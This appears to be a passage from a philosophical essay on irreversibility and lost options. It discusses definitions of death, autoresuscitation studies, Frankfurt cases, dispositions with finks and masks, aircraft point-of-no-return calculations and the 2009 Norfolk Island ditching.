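The philosopher Nada Gligorov has tried to limit what counts as possible. Her *Death and irreversibility* observes that almost anything is logically possible, even a return from the dead, so death is trivially reversible in that sense. *Is Death Irreversible?* (Gligorov, 2023) restricts the question to what is physically possible and to current possibilities for reversing the biological processes involved. She concludes that death is still irreversible, despite recent technology. This restriction sensibly rules out miracles, but because it refers to current possibilities,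 an invention could change whether a body counts as dead without changing the body. The European Society for Organ Transplantation was still seeking a unified definition when *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of its conference.

### Hershenov's frozen patients

Twenty years before Gligorov's paper, Hershenov (2003) argued in *The Problematic Role of "Irreversibility" in the Definition of Death* that a definition of death shouldn't mention what doctors can reverse. He argued that every reading of "irreversibility" leads to an absurd conclusion.

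Suppose first that a person is dead only if no possible technique could revive them. Hershenov imagines a future in which nearly everyone whose heart and lungs stop for good is frozen, in the hope that later doctors will be able to thaw and cure them. If this is possible, the frozen people aren't dead, and billions of them could remain alive for centuries. Almost all the dead would be victims of explosions and other violence that left nothing to preserve. If the laws of biology rule out revival, the frozen people are dead, but no coroner could know it.

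Restricting the means to those available in a given place avoids this but creates another problem. Two patients are in the same physical condition, one in a poorly equipped hospital and the other in an advanced American clinic that could revive them. By this standard, the first is dead and the second is alive. If we count any technique that exists anywhere, both are alive, but a patient today may still be alive in the same condition as a patient who was dead a century ago.

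Hershenov then returns to the freezers, at a time when a technique for revival exists. While frozen patients wait for transport to a centre that can use it, the last technicians who know the procedure die without having trained anyone else. The patients go from alive to dead at that moment, although nothing in their bodies has changed.

Under the remaining reading, a person is dead if nobody will revive them. Some philosophers think there are no facts yet about what people will freely do, in which case a frozen patient is neither dead nor alive. If there are such facts, whether the patient is alive today depends on what someone does later. Hershenov regards this as backward causation. He says a later event can make an earlier battle the first of a world war, but it can't determine whether the battle took place.

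His remedy, taken from a 1975 paper by Lawrence Becker, is to ask only whether the organism can restart itself. By this test, a sailor whose heart and lungs stop under water, and start again unaided after the waves throw him ashore, was never dead. The frozen patients are dead in both hospitals, because they can't thaw themselves. But the test also implies that anyone whose heart needs a paramedic to restart it has died and come back, which happens to thousands of people every day, and to some of them more than once.

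Hershenov accepts that drawback and a second one. If death is reversible, being dead is not enough to justify the taking of someone's organs, because this might prevent their revival. He would forbid it whenever revival is feasible or likely to become so soon. His view therefore still requires a judgment about what doctors can reverse, but uses it to decide when organs may be taken rather than whether someone is dead.

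Hershenov also considers the suggestion that to die is to stop existing. If a brain has liquefied, there is nothing left to repair. The philosophers Peter van Inwagen and Eric Olson hold that putting a destroyed organism's atoms back in place would only produce a duplicate. Hershenov replies that something can be dead and still exist, just as a broken engine still exists. If an intact frozen body is dead in this way, as it might be, the same problems return.

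The argument is persuasive if death is a state of the body itself, as Hershenov assumes. But an option, like the crew's chance of reaching the bank, also depends on who could act and with what. When the last technicians die, the frozen patients lose their chance of revival, even though their bodies haven't changed. Hershenov treats this result as absurd for death, but it is correct for an option. Becker's test is still useful as a first question because it separates a fish stock that would recover if people left it alone from one that needs help, though it doesn't establish whether help would work.

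### What the waiting time can establish

Doctors wait before declaring a donor dead in order to rule out autoresuscitation, the return of circulation without help. In 2007 Joffe reported waiting times from two minutes in Pittsburgh to twenty in Sweden. Supporters of short waits relied on the claim that circulation had never returned by itself after more than 65 seconds. Joffe and colleagues traced this claim to five studies from 1912 to 1970, with 108 patients in total. The studies reported only five patients whose hearts were monitored for more than two minutes after heart activity stopped. One study even described a 25-year-old woman whose heart restarted after two and a half minutes.

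Much better data came from Dhanani and colleagues' *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The study followed 631 adults in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands, all with care plans that ruled out CPR. Bedside staff reported any return of heart activity, and researchers later examined recordings of blood pressure and the heart's electrical activity. In the recordings, they counted a return when the pulse pressure, the rise in blood pressure with each beat, stayed below 5 mm of mercury for at least 60 seconds and then reached 5 mm again, together with at least one electrical heartbeat.

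The staff reported a return in 13 patients, and the recordings confirmed it in five, or 1% of the total. But among the 480 patients with complete recordings, the researchers found a return in 67, or 14%, including those five. The longest pause before a return was 4 minutes 20 seconds. About half of the 67 had only a single heartbeat, although one return lasted over 13 minutes. None of the 67 regained consciousness or survived. Most of the 14% were therefore brief events that a sensitive definition picked up. The recordings also show how much people at a bedside can miss, which is a further reason to distrust the older studies.

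Among 432 patients who were recorded for 30 minutes after being declared dead, none regained a pulse after more than five minutes without one. This doesn't make a later return impossible. If each patient has a chance p of one, the chance of seeing none in 432 patients is (1 − p)^432. That falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.85%, so the data can't rule out a rate of up to roughly 1 in 117. Dhanani and colleagues accordingly put the probability at less than 1% and concluded that their results support the usual five-minute wait, which is 40 seconds longer than the longest pause they saw. The result doesn't apply to patients whose doctors have tried CPR and stopped, since circulation has returned by itself up to ten minutes later in such cases.

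These figures cover only hearts that nobody tried to restart, so they can't show whether resuscitation would have worked. A heart that stayed still for half an hour might have responded to CPR in the fifth minute. Evidence about that has to come from patients someone tried to revive. In a Spanish study of cardiac arrests that Joffe cites, about 39% of patients survived to hospital discharge when CPR began after four to ten minutes, and none did when it began after more than twenty. Patients dying after the withdrawal of life support would surely do worse, but it is hard to maintain that nobody can reverse five minutes without circulation.

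A forecast that nobody will intervene also depends on people keeping to their plans. After declaring death, some transplant teams now restart circulation in the donor's body to protect the organs, while blocking blood flow to the brain. Dalle Ave and Bernat (2017), in *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, therefore require that no circulation to the brain resume after the declaration. Otherwise, the team could reverse the loss of circulation it had treated as permanent when declaring death.

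### Matching the reading to the decision

Den Hartogh's definition of "irreversible" suits someone who has to act. A loss is irreversible if reversing it would be incompatible with the laws of nature, given the patient's actual condition and the technology actually available. Whether a loss meets this definition doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so a doctor can consistently say that a loss is irreversible but that she isn't certain of it. How certain she needs to be is a separate question, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Doctors can accept a very small risk of error without changing the meaning of "irreversible".

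The choice of reading should depend on the decision. Someone deciding whether to attempt a reversal should ask whether any means they could use before the deadline would work, not whether anyone will reverse the loss. Someone deciding whether to send for help, or to preserve a thing until help arrives, should ask about means that exist elsewhere, and someone deciding whether to pay for research should ask what is possible at all. "Will not be reversed" is the right reading for people who can't affect the outcome and have to prepare for it. For example, if nobody is going to close a fishery, the owner of a cannery may reasonably sell up, but a fisheries minister shouldn't treat that prediction as a reason to give up on closing it.

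Each choice can cause a different harm if it turns out to be wrong. If the minister treats "will not" as "cannot", she may abandon a measure that would have worked, and nobody is likely to find out because it was never tried. If the cannery owner's forecast is wrong, he has sold a business that would have recovered. A hospital that considers only its own equipment may fail to call another hospital that could have sent a machine in time. A hospital that counts every machine in the world may keep a family waiting for a rescue that can't arrive. Calling a loss irreversible only when no possible means could ever reverse it protects best against giving up too soon. But almost nothing meets that standard, so people who apply it may go on paying for freezers for centuries, and surgeons who applied it to donors would lose organs that could have saved other patients.

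## Why nothing need look different when an option is lost

Some options disappear in plain view, as when a flood carries away a footbridge. But people often lose an option without noticing, because the change is hidden, far away or in someone else's mind, or because nothing has changed except the time. These cases need different precautions.

### Hidden damage and changed locks

A climbing rope that has touched battery acid can lose much of its strength while looking almost new. Before the acid reached it, the rope would have held a falling climber, and now it wouldn't. The change is in the rope itself, so a laboratory could find it by pulling a sample apart. Machines can have similar hidden failures.

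In other cases, examining the thing wouldn't reveal the loss. Suppose you keep a key to a friend's house for emergencies, and the friend changes the lock without telling you. The key hasn't changed, but it no longer opens the door. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick treats this power to open a door as an extrinsic disposition, one that a thing has partly because of its surroundings. Her 1999 thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions*, gives vulnerability as another example. A walled town becomes vulnerable when the army guarding the road leaves, even though the wall is intact.

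Some philosophers hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Park lists several of them, including David Lewis, in a reply to McKitrick, and denies that McKitrick's examples show otherwise. Someone who holds this view can say that the key still has the disposition it always had, which is to open locks of a certain shape, and that the door no longer has such a lock.

You can't get in under either description. The dispute is about which properties belong to the key, but the option of getting in depends on you, the key and the door together. People forget this when they check an option by checking the equipment. An inspector whose list says "spare key present and undamaged" will keep ticking that line after the friend changes the lock.

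### Jones and Black

A person can also lose an option because someone else is now ready to stop them. The best-known example comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and does nothing unless it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else. If so, Black would make sure that Jones decided on the action Black wanted and performed it.

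Black could use a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. To explain how Black could know in time what Jones was about to choose, Frankfurt supposes that Jones has often faced the same choice between A and B, and that his face has always twitched when he was about to choose A and never when he was about to choose B.

Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it, so Black never has to act. Everything happens as it would have without Black, but because of Black, Jones had no alternative. Someone who watched only Jones couldn't tell whether Black was ready to intervene.

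Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. He thought it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones, because Jones's lack of an alternative played no role in leading him to act. This also makes the loss hard to detect, since Jones does what he would have done if he had kept the alternative.

Ordinary institutions can produce similar cases. Suppose the chair of a company believes she can have its chief executive dismissed. Most of the other directors then privately agree to vote against her if she ever proposes it. She is satisfied with him and never does. The minutes of the next five board meetings are the same as they would have been without the agreement. If someone asks her whether she could remove him, she will point to the company's rules and mistakenly say yes.

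*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom", a common reply to the Jones case. Black needs a sign, such as the twitch, before he can step in. According to this reply, Jones had an alternative, even if a very thin one, because it was up to him whether to give the sign. This may or may not save the principle about responsibility. But it doesn't give Jones an option to avoid the action, because if he had given the sign, Black would have made him perform the action anyway.

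A different reply is that Jones keeps the ability to do otherwise and loses only the opportunity. As long as Black doesn't intervene, Jones can reason and choose as well as he could if Black were not there. If responsibility requires only the ability, the case doesn't refute the principle.

Frankfurt tried to prevent objections by letting readers choose Black's method. Black is ready to do whatever they think would make it impossible for Jones to do otherwise. But Black would use the method only if Jones were about to decide differently. Jones never is, so the method never affects him, and the reply about ability seems correct.

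Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, disagree about the case. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* has been important to compatibilists. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* also defends compatibilism, but calls this a bad way to defend it and says that anyone persuaded by the story "has been taken in" by a poor argument.

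We can determine whether Jones can still avoid the action without settling what he is responsible for. He has no opportunity to avoid it, so that option is lost. Training him to make better decisions would not restore the option, but removing Black would restore it at once. Likewise, a better understanding of the company's rules would not help the chair, who needs more votes on the board.

### Deadlines and event horizons

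In England, a creditor usually has six years to sue for a debt under an ordinary contract. The morning after that period ends, a creditor who has forgotten the date still has the same contract, evidence and debtor, but the debtor now has a defence that will normally defeat the claim. Nobody has damaged or decided anything overnight. This loss is easier to prevent than one with no date known in advance, because the creditor could have put the deadline in a diary six years earlier.

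Nothing inside a black hole's event horizon can get out, not even light. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls freely through the horizon notices nothing special at that moment. If the black hole is small, she will have died before reaching it, because gravity pulls much harder on her feet than on her head. If it is large enough, she crosses unharmed. The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 has a mass of about 6.5 billion suns, and she could live for up to about a day after entering one of that size. For the first hours, she might still think she could return.

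The position of the horizon can even depend on matter that hasn't arrived yet. If a huge hollow shell of matter collapses towards an astronaut floating in the empty space at its centre, the event horizon forms at the centre and grows outwards until it meets the shell. She can therefore be inside the horizon while the shell is still far away and the space around her is ordinary. She is trapped because a light signal she sent then would not reach the shell until the shell had collapsed too far to let it out.

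Nothing can escape from inside a black hole's event horizon by any means. A real spacecraft would lose the ability to return before it got that far, at whatever distance its engine became too weak to pull away. Nothing marks either limit. To locate them, an astronaut would have to calculate them from the amount, position and motion of the mass.

### Calculating an aircraft's point of no return

Pilots have to do a simpler calculation of the same kind on long flights over water. SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, a page in an online reference on aviation safety, uses three quantities:

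- E is the safe endurance in hours, which is the fuel at take-off, minus the minimum that must remain on arrival over the airfield, divided by the average fuel burn per hour.
- O is the ground speed on the way out.
- H is the ground speed on the way home.

After T hours the aircraft has covered a distance of O × T, so flying home would take O × T / H hours. The last moment to turn back is when the time already flown and the time needed to get home add up to the endurance:

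T + (O × T / H) = E, which gives T = E × H / (O + H).

Multiplying T by O gives the distance from the departure airfield to the point of no return. Code7700, a website for pilots, gives the formula for this distance but calls the point the "point of safe return".

Suppose an aircraft has a safe endurance of 6 hours and flies at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour) through the air. It has a 50-knot headwind on the way out, which would be a tailwind on the way home, so its ground speed is 350 knots out (O) and would be 450 knots home (H). The aircraft reaches the point of no return after 6 × 450 / 800 = 3.375 hours, or about 3 hours 22 minutes, when it is 1,181 nautical miles out.

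After 3 hours 12 minutes, the aircraft is 1,120 miles out and has 2.8 hours of fuel left above its reserve. It can return with the reserve intact only if it averages at least 400 knots. At 450 knots, it would be home in about two and a half hours, with nearly 20 minutes of fuel left above the reserve.

Now suppose that the wind over the ocean behind the aircraft changes, so that the aircraft would average only 350 knots on the way home. The return flight would take 3.2 hours, 24 minutes too long to get back with the reserve intact, so that option is lost. With H at 350, the formula puts the point of no return at exactly 3 hours, which was 12 minutes ago. But the change in the wind has not affected the fuel gauges, the engines or the air around the aircraft. The crew's flight plan still shows ten minutes in which to turn back, and it will stay wrong until somebody tells them about the wind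 and they redo the calculation.

The wind could also restore the option. If it swung back five minutes later, the crew could again get home with the reserve intact. If they had heard only about the first change, they would be wrong to think they had passed the point of no return.

An aircraft that is past this point may still be in no danger. In the 1954 disaster film *The High and the Mighty*, the navigator of an airliner over the Pacific announces dramatically that they have just passed the point of no return. An article by AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that the announcement had no meaning, because the point concerns only a return to the departure airfield. The crew could still fly on to their destination or, on many routes, divert to another airfield. Losing the option to return becomes serious when the crew can't land at the destination or divert elsewhere.

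### Norfolk Island, 18 November 2009

This happened to the crew of a small jet flying as an air ambulance from Apia, in Samoa, to Norfolk Island, a remote Australian island in the Pacific. Two pilots, a doctor, a nurse, a patient and her husband were on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching involving Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind* (2017), the report of a reopened investigation, reconstructs the flight from cockpit voice and flight data recorders, radio traffic and interviews. The times below are in UTC, the standard time in aviation.

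The aircraft took off at 0545 with about 7,200 pounds of fuel, although its tanks could hold about 8,700. The captain had obtained a good forecast, with scattered cloud at 2,000 feet and visibility of at least 10 km. With that forecast, the rules didn't require him to carry enough fuel to reach another airfield if he couldn't land at Norfolk Island. The ATSB calculated that, on the way there, he could divert with the required reserves to Noumea in New Caledonia until about 0844, or to Nadi in Fiji until about 0900.

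The weather at the island began to worsen at about 0700. The table shows the main reports and which reached the crew. "Broken" cloud covers five to seven eighths of the sky, and "scattered" cloud three or four eighths. On their chosen approach, the pilots could descend to 484 feet above the end of the runway, but no lower unless they could see where they were landing.

| Time of report | Cloud at Norfolk Island | Did the crew hear it? | Could they still divert with reserves intact? |
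|---|---|---|---|
| 0739 | Overcast at 1,100 ft | No | Yes |
| 0800 | Overcast at 1,100 ft | Yes, at 0802 | Yes |
| 0803 (new forecast) | Broken at 1,000 ft | No | Yes |
| 0830 | Broken at 300 ft, overcast at 900 ft | No | Yes |
| 0902 | Scattered at 500 ft, broken at 1,100 ft | Yes, at 0905 | No |
| 0928 | Broken at 300 ft | Yes, at once | No |

The reports of 0800 and 0902 allowed a landing, but the 0830 report did not. It came out 14 minutes before the limit for Noumea and half an hour before the limit for Nadi, but nobody passed it on to the crew. The captain naturally concluded from the two reports he received that the weather was getting worse only gradually. An officer in Nadi had probably also reassured him by mistake at 0801, when he read out an older report over the radio and gave the height of some cloud as 6,000 feet instead of 600.

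The cockpit recording, which begins at 0822, contains no discussion of the point of no return. The captain later said he had estimated it regularly during the flight, but he couldn't recall when or where it was. From 0848 to 0900, the pilots talked about their route for the next leg, from Norfolk Island to Melbourne. The ATSB estimated that they lost their last chance to divert with reserves intact at 0900, when they were discussing how much fuel they would need for Melbourne.

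The crew learned 28 minutes later that they might need to divert, when the captain first spoke to the radio operator on the island. The operator told him the weather was deteriorating, with broken cloud at 300 feet. Both pilots sound noticeably more anxious on the recording after this. But the captain still expected to land. The night before, an operator had told him that the automatic weather station was reporting much worse conditions than were visible from the runway, so he asked for someone to go out and look. At 0938 the operator came back, reported rain over the runway, and asked whether the crew had an alternate airport. The captain said they didn't.

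The crew made four approaches but could not land, and ditched in the sea at about 1026. The nurse and the first officer were seriously injured, but all six people got out, and a search vessel rescued them 85 minutes later.

The captain knew the state of his own aircraft well. He believed the fuel gauges were reading about 300 pounds too low, and at 0909 he said the correct figure was just over 2,000 pounds. The ATSB puts it at 2,040. His mistake was about the cloud over an island nearly 300 miles away, and his instruments couldn't have corrected it.

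The investigators couldn't observe the loss either. They had both recorders and years to study them, but they still had to calculate the times of 0844 and 0900 from estimates of the fuel on board, forecast winds and an assumed engine setting. The captain's method gives 0852 and 0903. The ATSB also says the aircraft may have had slightly more or less fuel than it estimated.

These times apply only to diversions that would have left the required fuel reserves. At 0907, just after the crew heard the 0902 report, the aircraft was 428 nautical miles from Noumea with about 2,090 pounds of fuel. It was burning about 1,310 pounds an hour and covering about 330 nautical miles an hour. At those rates, the trip to Noumea would have taken 1.3 hours and about 1,700 pounds of fuel. On this rough estimate, the crew could probably still have reached Noumea, with dangerously little fuel left. The ATSB notes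 that pilots who can't land at their destination sometimes choose to arrive elsewhere with less than the required reserve. "They could no longer divert" was therefore true at 0907 under the fuel-planning rules, but probably false for a crew who knew they would otherwise have to ditch.

According to the ATSB, with full tanks the aircraft would have begun its descent at 0940 with at least 2,400 pounds of fuel, enough to reach Noumea or Auckland. By then the crew had heard three reports of cloud too low for landing, and the investigators think they would very likely have diverted. The extra fuel would have kept that option open until after the crew learned they needed it.

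### Whether there must be a difference somewhere

In all of these cases, something relevant had changed, even if only the date. Most philosophers would say that no one can lose an option without some such change. They hold that modal facts, which are facts about what can or would happen, depend on non-modal facts about what is actually the case. On this view, if two situations are alike in every non-modal respect and have the same laws of nature, an attempt has the same chance of success in both.

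The view is attractive because the alternative is that objects can differ only in their merely possible behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "a mysterious way for objects to differ". If one of two ropes would hold a climber and the other wouldn't, we expect some further difference to explain this, such as damage to the fibres. Philosophers call the property that explains a disposition its causal basis. As *Unfinkable dispositions* notes, the basis need not be intrinsic to the object, so the key's power to open the door could have a basis that includes the lock.

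In *The metaphysics of dispositions*, McKitrick argues that bare dispositions, which have no separate causal basis, are possible. Opponents appeal to the principle that every truth needs a truthmaker, something in the world that makes it true. If it is true that a rope would hold, they say, something about the rope must make it true. McKitrick argues that this doesn't rule out bare dispositions. A believer in them can answer that the disposition is itself something in the world, so it can be the truthmaker.

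Even if McKitrick is right that bare dispositions are possible, we can expect to find that when people lose an option in practice, something else has changed too. Two ropes might in principle match fibre for fibre although only one would hold, but we already know that the strength of a rope depends on its fibres. The likeliest examples of bare dispositions are properties of fundamental particles, such as the charge of an electron, and people do not lose options because electrons change their charge.

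But people have to work out which facts an option depends on before they can check them, and that is often hard. The chair's option depends on a conversation she never heard, and the aircraft's depends on wind hundreds of miles behind it. Hershenov's frozen patients lose their chance of revival when some technicians die in another building.

### Seeing that something can be done

Perhaps we can sometimes see whether an option is open without working anything out. Strohminger (2015), in *Perceptual Knowledge of Nonactual Possibilities*, argues that we can know through perception that some things could have been otherwise, although philosophers have often assumed that the senses show us only what is actually the case. You look at a mug and judge that you can reach it, or at a tree and judge that you can climb it. You make such judgements quickly, without conscious reasoning, and you are very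 reliable at some of them. If you know that you can reach a mug but leave it where it is, you know about a possibility that nobody has realised.

To show that this knowledge comes from perception, Strohminger uses a test based on how we talk. We say "I could see that" when we perceive a fact directly. After reading a thermometer, you can say "I saw that it was 18 degrees", but not "I could see that it was 18 degrees", because you saw only the thermometer. But it is natural to say "I could see that I could reach the mug".

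People who misjudge whether they can jump across a ravine tend to come to harm, so we should also expect evolution to have made humans good at such judgements.

Training can extend what people know by perception. A beginner identifies an oriole by noting its markings and reasoning from them, but an experienced birdwatcher just sees that it is an oriole. Strohminger thinks the same can happen with judgements about what is possible. She doesn't claim that we see merely possible events, or that we can learn everything we can do through perception. A mathematician may know that she can prove a conjecture, but she can't know this by looking.

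Strohminger's argument is convincing for mugs and trees, and it rules out the claim that people never see an option disappear. If someone moves the mug to the far end of the table, you can presumably see that you can't reach it any more. But suppose someone glues the mug to the table while you are out of the room. When you come back, it looks the same as before, and you judge just as quickly that you can pick it up. Such judgements are usually reliable because mugs are usually loose, but you can't see from your chair that this one isn't.

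We are good at judging whether a mug is within reach because the relevant facts are nearly always in view and we have had years of practice with our own arms. Most of the options in this section depend partly on facts that are out of view. A pilot can see the reading on his fuel gauge, but he has to infer from the reading, the distance and the wind that he can reach Nadi. With enough experience, he may do this without noticing, but his conclusion still depends on a wind he can't see.

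Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri discuss a case closer to the pilot's, asking how we can know whether a candidate who lost an election could easily have won. They argue that the same mental capacities give us knowledge of every kind of objective possibility, and they use this to explain the roles of counterfactual reasoning and imagination. For example, we suppose that the candidate had campaigned in one more city and work out how people would have voted.

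We usually judge whether an option is open by supposing that the agent tries it and working out what would happen. To do this we use a model of the situation, which is a set of assumptions about the equipment, the surroundings, other people and the time available. The answer can't be more reliable than those assumptions. A single false one can make a lost option seem open, or an open one seem lost, even if the reasoning is perfect.

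For each assumption, it therefore helps to ask how we would find out if it became false, and how soon. The pilots flying to Norfolk Island could check their fuel and ground speed in a few seconds, but they would learn about the cloud only if someone in Fiji or New Zealand passed on a report. Between 0739 and 0830, three reports came out that they never received, so hearing nothing was poor evidence that the weather was still good enough. If they had asked for the latest weather again soon after 0830, they might have learned that the cloud was already too low for landing while they still had almost half an hour to turn for Nadi.

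## What one attempt to use an option shows

The crew of the boat above the falls could try to work out whether their engine would start from its age and the smell of petrol, or they could pull the cord. Pulling the cord makes the "if" part of the counterfactual true, so the crew no longer have to rely on assumptions about the engine. If the fuel line has split, the engine won't start, even if no one had considered that possibility.

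Trying to use an option gives the most direct evidence of whether it is open. One attempt isn't proof, because it shows what happened once, and an option is open only if trying would probably succeed.

### A missed putt and a lucky dart

The example of the golfer who misses an easy putt comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin. In 1956 he described missing a very short putt himself and being annoyed because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in exactly the conditions he faced, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green, and he thought further attempts might confirm this.

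A failure therefore doesn't entail inability, and a success doesn't entail ability, as when Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bull. Suppose we are 99% sure that a stranger is hopeless, meaning that he hits the bull with one dart in a hundred, and think there is a 1% chance that he is an expert who hits it with half his darts. If his first dart hits the bull, the chance that he is hopeless falls only to 66%. If the second dart hits it too, the chance falls to about 4%.

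The same reasoning applies to options. Suppose a town has a flood gate that nobody has closed for years, and engineers think there is a 10% chance that it has seized for good. If it hasn't seized, it closes on 95% of attempts, and the other 5% fail for temporary reasons. If it has seized, it never closes.

Imagine 1,000 gates like this one, of which 100 have seized and 900 still work. On the first attempt, all 100 seized gates fail, and so do 45 of the working ones. Seized gates account for 100 of the 145 failures, so one failure raises the probability that the option is lost from 10% to 69%. On a second attempt, the 100 seized gates fail again, along with about two of the 45 working ones if the failures are independent. Two failures therefore raise the probability to 98%.

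The general rule uses odds, which are the chance that the option is lost divided by the chance that it is open:

odds after a failure = odds before × (chance of failure if lost ÷ chance of failure if open)

The odds that the gate has seized start at 1 to 9, and each failure multiplies them by 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Failure is weaker evidence if the gate is unreliable. If a working gate closed on only 60% of attempts, one failure would raise the probability of seizure to 22%, and three would raise it to 63%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If someone serviced the gate last month and the engineers put the chance of seizure at 1%, one failure by the reliable gate would raise it to only 17%.

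### When a second failure adds little

The jump from 69% to 98% assumes that the two failures are independent, meaning that a working gate that failed once is no more likely than usual to fail the next time. A branch stuck in the track breaks this assumption, because it will still be there in five minutes. So does a manual with the wrong instructions, if the same operators follow it twice. The first attempt can also make the second less likely to succeed by draining a battery or straining a motor. When the option is to get past an opponent, the first attempt may warn them.

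Suppose that half of a working gate's failures have a cause that is still present at the second attempt. Two failures then raise the probability of seizure to 81% instead of 98%. If the cause is always still present, the second failure leaves the probability at 69%. After a failure, the operators should therefore clear the track and check the manual before pressing the button again, because a failure after they have removed the likely causes is much stronger evidence that the gate has seized.

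These figures concern only whether the gate has seized. If the branch is too heavy to move before the river rises, the town loses the option of closing the gate for that flood, even though the hinges are sound.

A successful attempt is also limited evidence. If the gate closes on a dry afternoon in August, that is good evidence that the same operators could have closed it again an hour later. It is weaker evidence that they could close it on a January night with the river against the gate. The evidence also weakens with age, which is why people repeat tests at intervals.

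### Martin's wire

The errors described so far are due to chance, and more attempts would correct them. Other tests give misleading results no matter how often people repeat them. Philosophers identified the main types of misleading test while arguing about dispositions.

They argued against the simple conditional analysis. In the version in David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), an object is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s at t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all explicitly endorsed this analysis.

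C. B. Martin published his counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994, after it had circulated among philosophers for years. A wire is live if it has the disposition to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. In Martin's example, a dead wire is attached to an "electro-fink", a device that detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is live, even though it is dead as long as nothing touches it.

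A test of an option can create the option it is meant to detect, as happens with the electro-fink. Suppose the town council announces that it will inspect the flood gate on Friday. The maintenance crew greases the hinges and clears the track on Thursday, and the gate closes on Friday. The inspector correctly records a success, but the gate would have stuck on most other days of the year.

Martin's device can also run in reverse, cutting off the current in a live wire whenever a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow if someone touched the wire, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it is dead. People make a similar error about an option when they count on something that is there only until somebody uses it. For example, the flood gate's motor may have an old fuse that blows as soon as the motor draws its full current. Engineers who examine the gate, the motor and the fuse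 separately will find all three in order.

An emergency can remove the option, just as an attempt to use it can. If the gate's motor gets its power from a substation on the river bank, the gate may close in every test but stop working in the first hour of a flood. A loan has the same weakness if the bank can cancel it when the borrower's finances get worse.

Lewis considered an objection about timing. If the device takes a moment to react, some current will flow first, which shows that the wire was live. If the device reacts instantly, the case is too strange for us to trust our intuitions about it. He answered that many effects take time. If the effect in question is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone, a device that reacts quickly but not instantly, such as an ordinary circuit breaker, can stop it partway.

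A pump that overheats after ten minutes will pass a one-minute test, so a test needs to last as long as the job it is meant to represent.

Other critics said that the wire and its device should count as a single object with a more complicated disposition. Lewis replied with the example of a sorcerer who likes an ordinary glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it from breaking. The glass is an exact duplicate of other, fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concluded that it is fragile too. The sorcerer is like Black in Frankfurt's story, who waits and never has to act.

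Someone who needs to break the glass, though, cares that striking it wouldn't work. Finks are counterexamples to the simple conditional as an account of what the glass is like, but not to the definition of an open option, which is about what would happen if the agent tried.

### Blocked effects and imitated ones

A mask blocks a disposition's effect but, unlike a fink, leaves the disposition in place. For example, if someone drops a box containing a fragile glass, packing material can absorb the blow and keep the glass from breaking, though the glass remains as fragile as ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this example to Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998).

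A large log in the track masks the flood gate. An attempt to use the gate fails, even though the gate, the motor and the operators are all as good as before. Someone who sees only the failure may order a new motor when the town just needs to remove the log. The option is lost while the log is there, but a crew could restore it in an hour. A mask can also be absent during a test in dry weather and present when the gate is needed, because floods carry logs.

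Bird's own example is an antidote. A poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but a person who then takes the antidote will live, though the poison may already have done some harm. *Teleological Dispositions* points out that a poison can be killing you even though it need not kill you in the end. An attempt to use an option can likewise begin well and then stop. Suppose a government closes a fishery and most of the boats return to port in the first week, but a court suspends the order in the third week. A minister who judged the attempt after ten days would have called it a success. The stock recovers only if the closure lasts, so the minister would have needed to wait longer to tell whether the option worked.

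The last type is a mimic, in which something other than the disposition produces the effect. Lewis's example, which he took from Daniel Nolan, is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. A man known as the Hater of Styrofoam is nearby, and whenever he hears that sound, he comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore end up broken if someone struck it, but it doesn't seem fragile.

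In a drill, a mimic makes an option appear to work because the drill's conditions differ from those of the emergency. Suppose the town tests its gate when the river is low, and the inspector checks whether the street behind it stays dry. The street does stay dry, but with the river that low it would have stayed dry even if the gate had been open.

How misleading a passed test is depends on how often a lost option would also pass. For the flood gate, the starting chance of loss was 10%, and a working gate passes 95% of the time. If a seized gate could never pass, one pass would show that the gate hasn't seized. If a seized gate would pass 80% of the time because the inspector looks at the street rather than the gate, one pass lowers the probability of loss only from 10% to 8.6%. Before running a test, people should therefore ask how likely a lost option would be to pass it.

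### Lewis's repair

Lewis wanted to keep the link between dispositions and conditionals, so he changed the conditional. He assumed that every disposition has a causal basis, and that this basis is intrinsic to the object. On his revised analysis, an object x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t, and there is some later time t′, such that:

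- if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′,
- then s and x's having B would together cause x to give r, and this cause would leave out no relevant property of x itself.

The analysis now gives the right answer for the live wire with the reversed electro-fink. If a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept the property that makes it live, current would flow, so the wire is live. In fact the wire would lose that property, but in applying the analysis we suppose that it would keep it. The dead wire is also correctly classified as dead, because it doesn't yet have a property that would make it conduct.

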